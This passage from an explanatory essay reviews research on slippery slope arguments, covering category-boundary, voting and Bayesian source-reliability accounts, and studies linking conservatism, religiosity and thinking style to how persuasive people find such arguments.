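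Corner links his account to research on attitudes, which finds that people see a message close to their own view as closer than it is, and one far from it as further away. If people compare B with A in this way, accepting a mild A could have the opposite effect and make an extreme B look worse. The exemplar model can't produce this effect, because in it admitting one case can only raise the chances that others are admitted.

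Real cases can help, but they are hard to interpret. Volokh quotes Sandra Starr, vice-chair of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, who said in 1993 that there was no "slippery slope" from the commission's action on cigarette machines to a total ban on smoking in public places. She said the commission was worried about the machines because children could use them. The commission later banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns.

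So B did follow A, even though an official had denied that it would. We can't tell from this whether A contributed, because growing concern about second-hand smoke could have led to the ban anyway. Someone looking for examples of slippery slopes is also more likely to notice Princeton than a town that restricted cigarette machines and stopped there. To estimate the effect of A, we would need to compare places that adopted it with similar places that did not, and see how many in each group later adopted B. None of the experiments on category boundaries makes this comparison.

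According to another post on Volokh's blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, an earlier decision may have helped bring about B, even though people easily assume, once a law is in force, that powerful social forces made it inevitable.

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, Volokh suggests that one law can make another more likely even when the two aren't very similar, because people often infer from a law's existence that the reasons behind it are probably sound. They may then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. Which reasons they infer depends on what they think the law was for. If people in Princeton thought the rule on machines was meant to protect children, it would add little support for a ban in taverns, but it might add more if they thought the aim was to discourage smoking in general.

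### A slope on which nobody changes their mind

Volokh's article also describes a mechanism that does not require anyone's attitudes to change. For example, a town might be choosing between no street cameras, cameras that do not store pictures or recognise faces (A), and cameras that do both (B). We might expect people at either extreme to prefer the compromise to the opposite extreme. Volokh calls such preferences *single-peaked* because each person has a favourite option and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction.

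But some people may oppose cameras only because of the cost. If the town buys them anyway, these people would rather have the full system than the basic one, to get value for the money. They like both extremes better than the middle, so their preferences are *multi-peaked*. Suppose the town's voters divide like this:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
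| 40%, who want cameras but fear stored pictures | A | No cameras | B |
| 35%, who object to the cost | No cameras | B | A |
| 25%, who want as much surveillance as possible | B | A | No cameras |

In a vote between A and no cameras, A wins by 65% to 35%. The town then votes on whether to add storage and face recognition (B), and B beats A by 60% to 40%, even though 75% of voters would have preferred no cameras to B. Going back is now difficult because the money has been spent, so removing the cameras would save little for the voters who objected to the cost.

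The 40% who voted for A helped bring about the result they like least. A slippery slope argument against A would have been good advice for them, although nobody in the town came to see B more favourably. That argument would not meet the four-part definition of a slippery slope argument that Corner and his co-authors use. They nevertheless mention the mechanism in their 2006 paper and apply it to ID cards, where some voters would prefer no cards at all but would choose a compulsory scheme over a costly half-measure.

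Corner suggests an experiment in which people state their position on a political issue and then vote on the options. He predicts that slippery slope arguments will seem stronger on issues where people consistently like the middle option least. That condition is stricter than necessary, because in the camera example the town ends up with B even though the middle option is the first choice of the largest group and the last choice of only 35%. A better test would use issues where most people prefer A to no change and most also prefer B to A, then check whether those who want A but not B find the argument more convincing once they know how everyone else would vote.

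## How the speaker and the listener affect the judgement

In the experiments described so far, participants usually knew little about the person making the slippery slope argument, and the researchers averaged everyone's ratings. In real debates, listeners have their own beliefs and values, and they often know which side the speaker is on. Both can change how convincing an argument seems.

### What listeners infer about the speaker

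People who hear "If Amy eats oysters, she gets very sick" tend to conclude that Amy doesn't eat oysters. In *Utility conditionals as consequential arguments*, Bonnefon (2012) studies if-then statements like this one, in which at least one part is good or bad for somebody. For each part, he notes who could bring it about, whom it would affect, and whether the effect would be good, bad or neutral. Listeners then draw a conclusion from everyday assumptions about how people decide, such as that people help others when they lose nothing by doing so.

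These inferences can lead people to reject a conclusion that follows logically. Suppose Zoe will buy a new dress if someone invites her to a party, and someone does. Nearly everyone concludes that she will buy the dress. But if they also learn that buying it would leave her unable to pay the rent, most reject that conclusion.

Slippery slope arguments are if-then statements of this kind, but listeners infer from them that the speaker is against A. They can hardly infer that other people won't accept A, because the speaker usually fears that they will. Bonnefon gives a similar reading of the claim that ratifying the Kyoto accord would cause a severe economic downturn.

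Bonnefon's theory predicts which conclusion people draw by default. He says it does not yet explain much about how strong an argument is, and he does not regard it as a rival to the Bayesian account of slippery slopes. He thinks the effects of probability and harm may extend to threats, promises and warnings, while the effect of similarity between A and B is probably specific to slippery slopes. His own experiment, with 39 students in Toulouse, used four randomly generated statements and no slippery slope arguments.

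Haigh, Wood and Stewart (2016), in *Slippery Slope Arguments imply opposition to change*, tested directly whether people infer that someone who makes a slippery slope argument opposes the change. They wrote 24 arguments, far more than the Cardiff studies used, so the results of this one depend less on the wording of a few examples. In one argument, a woman called Carly says that legalising voluntary euthanasia will ultimately lead to legalising involuntary euthanasia.

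In the first study, 23 people read all 24 arguments and wrote down what they could infer about the speaker's attitude to A. In 76.8% of their answers they said that the speaker opposed A, in 0.5% that the speaker supported it, and in 6.3% that they could infer nothing. The remaining answers paraphrased the argument or were irrelevant.

In the second study, 45 students rated the same arguments on several scales from 0 to 100. The worse they thought B was, the more strongly they thought the argument implied that people should reject A (r = .85, where 1 is a perfect correlation). They put the chance of B at 0.18 overall and at 0.25 if A went ahead.

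Haigh and his co-authors conclude that the arguments raised the perceived probability of B. But the students gave both figures while looking at the argument and might have given the same figures without it. The result shows that they thought B more likely with A than without it, but it doesn't show that the argument changed their minds.

A small difference like this can still be a good reason to reject A. The figure of 0.18 includes the possibility that A goes ahead, so it is higher than the chance of B without A. For example, if the chance of A were 0.3, the chance of B without A would be 0.15, and accepting A would add 0.10. By the decision rule, people should then reject A if B is more than ten times as bad as A is good.

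### When the argument does not fit the speaker

The third study used an eye tracker to test whether people infer the speaker's attitude unprompted as they read. Twenty-four students read short stories containing the arguments. Carly, for instance, strongly opposed legal euthanasia in one version and strongly supported it in another, and in a third her view was unknown. The researchers measured how long readers took to get past the second half of her argument, including time spent looking back.

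Readers took 2,243 milliseconds when the speaker supported A, compared with 1,888 when she opposed it and 1,857 when her view was unknown. They apparently expected someone who makes a slope argument to oppose A, and slowed down when she supported it. The delay was clear when the researchers compared readers, but it did not meet their strict threshold when they compared the 24 arguments, so it is less certain that the delay holds for slope arguments in general.

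In the fourth study, 45 more students read the same stories and rated from −5 to +5 how far they agreed that "the speaker makes a persuasive argument". The average rating was close to zero when the speaker opposed A or her view was unknown, and below zero when she supported A. The evidence that a known opponent was more persuasive than a speaker whose view was unknown was borderline, so the main effect was that students found speakers less persuasive when their argument conflicted with their stated view.

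This penalty is a little surprising, because someone who favours legal euthanasia has a reason to play down its risks, so her warning might seem more believable than an opponent's. But the students may have thought she was confused, or doubted that she saw involuntary euthanasia as bad. They may also have taken the question to be about how well she argued for her own side, which she did badly however good the warning was. Asking them how likely they thought B was after each version would have helped to separate these explanations.

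### How trust in the source enters the calculation

The Bayesian account has a place for the speaker too, because a warning is a piece of evidence and some sources are more reliable than others. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, work out how reliability should affect a listener. The chance of hearing a report if a claim is true is:

P(report | true) = P(report | true, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | true, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

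The same formula gives the chance of hearing the report if the claim is false. The ratio of these two chances determines how far the report should shift the listener's belief.

Suppose two listeners both start with a 0.2 degree of belief that accepting A will lead to B, and an expert then warns that it will. They agree that a reliable expert would give this warning 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, and that an unreliable one would give it half the time either way. The listeners differ only in how likely they think the expert is to be reliable:

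| | Chance of the warning if true | Chance of the warning if false | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener who thinks the expert is 80% likely to be reliable | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Listener who thinks the expert is 20% likely to be reliable | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

If B would do 100 units of harm and can happen only if A does, and A has a benefit of 30 units, the first listener should oppose A and the second should accept it. Both heard the same argument, and neither made a mistake. Trust also limits how much any evidence can change their beliefs. Even if reliable experts were never wrong, the first listener's belief could not rise above 0.69, because this expert might be unreliable.

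Hahn and colleagues tested whether content and source interact in this way, though not with slope arguments. They asked 97 sixth-formers how convinced a person should be by arguments such as one that a drug is safe because studies found no side effects. The sixth-formers gave higher ratings when the argument rested on fifty studies instead of one, and when it came from the journal *Science* instead of a circular email. The number of studies mattered more when the source was *Science*, as the formula predicts for these cases.

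A second experiment measured how far 120 students changed their own minds about an energy drink. The source made a reliable difference only for an argument of medium strength, which moved students more when it came from a consumer watchdog than from a circular email. The researchers say this also fits the theory, because a trusted source can have a larger or smaller advantage depending on how convincing the argument is. But a theory that allows for both patterns is harder to prove wrong unless researchers measure people's beliefs closely enough to predict which pattern will occur.

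### Some people expect slippery slopes more than others

*On a slippery slope to intolerance* (Adelman, Verkuyten and colleagues, 2021) introduced a scale that measures how strongly a person believes in slippery slopes in general. People rate six statements, such as "Small concessions often go from bad to worse", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In Bayesian terms, someone who agrees with these statements starts with a high P(B|A) before hearing the details of any particular case.

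Adelman and his co-authors ran five studies with 5,974 people in total. People who scored higher on the researchers' scale were less tolerant of freedoms for groups they did not belong to, even after the researchers allowed for key demographic and psychological differences. They were also less tolerant of debated behaviours in two countries, and agreed more with real-world slippery slope examples across the political spectrum. This suggests that the scale measures more than support for one side's conclusions.

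Later studies give the scale some further support. Among 381 Americans, scores correlated at .62 with ratings of actual slippery slope arguments. In Türkiye the correlation was weaker, at .42, and the six statements were less internally consistent. The later studies did not check whether people score similarly when they retake the test months later, as they should if the scale measures a lasting trait.

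### Political outlook

Anderson et al. (2025), in *"And the Next Thing You Know . . ."*, asked whether these differences follow political lines, and whether extremists, liberals or conservatives would find slope arguments most convincing. A reason to expect this of liberals came from the psychologist Nick Haslam's work on "concept creep", the widening of concepts such as abuse to cover new cases like neglect. Concept creep resembles category boundary reappraisal and mostly affects ideas about harm, which liberals stress more in their moral views.

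The researchers ran 15 studies, mostly using everyday arguments and avoiding politically charged topics. One example was that if Dan spends an extra $5 today, he will spend an extra $20 tomorrow, and before you know it he'll be completely broke. Participants rated the arguments and placed themselves on a scale from liberal or left-wing to conservative or right-wing. The table covers the first seven samples. In it, β shows how strongly two measures are related, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect link.

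| Participants | What they rated | Link with conservatism (β) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people in the US | How logical | .31 |
| 276 students at a US university | How logical | .16 |
| 251 people in the US | How logical | .30 |
| 251 people in the US | How likely | .16 |
| 214 people in the Netherlands | How logical | .19 |
| 200 people in Finland | How logical | .22 |
| 200 people in Chile | How logical | .24 |

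Across all 14 survey samples, the correlation between conservatism and ratings of slippery slope arguments averaged .24. Conservatives gave higher ratings quite consistently, but political outlook accounted for only about 6% of the variation between people. Political extremity had no reliable effect on average.

Most of these arguments, including the one about Dan, don't meet the four-part definition, because they don't predict any change in what people find acceptable. The result for liberals is therefore not evidence against the category account.

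Anderson et al. also looked for a difference between conservatives and liberals in ordinary writing. In February 2024 they collected about 57,000 comments from four political communities on Reddit. They had ChatGPT rate how much each comment relied on slippery slope thinking, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (not at all) to 2 (a lot). The average was 0.47 in the conservative communities and 0.40 in the liberal ones, a very small difference.

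ChatGPT gave the same code as human readers for 67.5% of a sample of 391 comments, but the reported agreement statistic implies that about 51% would have matched by chance. The timing may also have affected the results, because a Democrat was president and conservatives may have had more government proposals to warn against.

### Full chains and shortened ones

General pessimism about outcomes doesn't seem to explain why conservatives rate slippery slope arguments more highly. To test this explanation, Anderson et al. gave some of 500 participants the full arguments and others a version without the middle step, such as "If Dan spends that extra $5 today, he'll soon be completely broke." Conservatism predicted higher ratings for the full arguments (β = .20) but not for the shortened ones (β = −.01), whereas general pessimism should have raised both.

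On average, participants also rated the full chains as more logical. If "logical" means "probable", this is a problem for the Bayesian account, because Dan spending $20 tomorrow *and* then going broke cannot be more likely than Dan going broke by any route. But participants may have rated how well the argument explained its prediction, which a middle step does improve. The change from "before you know it" to "soon" could also have affected the ratings. Asking participants for probabilities would have shown whether they were making an error.

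### What happens when people slow down

Anderson et al. attribute the political difference partly to intuitive thinking. In a study of 404 people, they combined two questionnaires about thinking style with the number of mistakes on four trick questions. For example, if Emily's father has three daughters and the first two are named April and May, what is the third's name? June comes to mind, but the answer is Emily. Conservatives scored as more intuitive on the combined measure, and this accounted for a little over a quarter of the link between conservatism and ratings of slippery slope arguments.

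In an experiment with 501 people, half agreed to think carefully and had to wait ten seconds before rating each argument. Their average rating was 4.00 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.49 for the others. Conservatives in the careful group gave an average rating of 4.00, compared with 4.97 for other conservatives, while the average for liberals was only 0.21 lower in the careful group. The link between conservatism and higher ratings was also weaker in that group, at .12 compared with .25. However, a difference this large between the two links would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the experiment does not establish that deliberation affects conservatives more.

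A later American study by two of the same researchers also weakens the intuition explanation. Conservatism had almost no correlation with any of the three measures of thinking style, and slippery slope thinking was at most weakly correlated with them.

*Slippery slope thinking links religiosity to punishment* (Anderson, Ruisch and Kouchaki, 2026) found that conservatism barely predicted slippery slope thinking once the researchers accounted for religiosity (β = .03), so religiosity may explain some of the difference between conservatives and liberals. Across eight samples from the US, India and Türkiye, more religious people tended to engage in more slippery slope thinking, and people who did so tended to favour more punishment for wrongdoers. Anderson and colleagues suggest that people punish small offences to prevent larger ones. The links were weaker in Türkiye, and most of the evidence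 is correlational, so it can't establish which attitude leads to which.

### Does the political gap count against the Bayesian account?

Under this account, people with different beliefs can reasonably rate the same argument differently. The gap is compatible with the account, because conservatives in the fourth sample in the table thought the chains of events more likely to happen. They may also think the outcomes worse, but the researchers did not measure this.

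But if we can explain any difference in ratings by supposing that people have different beliefs, no rating could count against the theory. None of these studies checked whether the gap between conservatives and liberals remains among people who agree about probability and harm. Researchers could ask each participant how likely B is with and without A, how bad B would be and how good A would be. They could then check whether conservatives and liberals who give the same answers still rate the argument differently. If they do, something outside the decision rule affects their judgements.

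It would also help to include strong and weak versions of each argument, as the Cardiff researchers did, because a conservative could rate every argument a point higher than a liberal does and still be just as good at telling strong from weak.

Slowing down for ten seconds lowered participants' ratings by about half a point, even though they received no new facts. Perhaps they thought of ways the chain could break, such as Dan noticing his bank balance, and lowered their estimate of P(B|A). If so, quick ratings don't reflect everything people know. But participants may also have taken the instruction to think carefully as a sign that they should distrust the arguments.

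We can't tell from either explanation whose ratings were more accurate. Anderson et al. suggest that slippery slope thinking may make "small societal changes seem more disastrous than they are", but they did not measure how such changes turn out. Lower ratings are better only if the arguments are weaker than people first think. According to one of the everyday arguments, someone who is ten minutes late today will be an hour late tomorrow and eventually stop turning up. Researchers could ask liberals and conservatives how often this happens, then compare their answers with attendance records.
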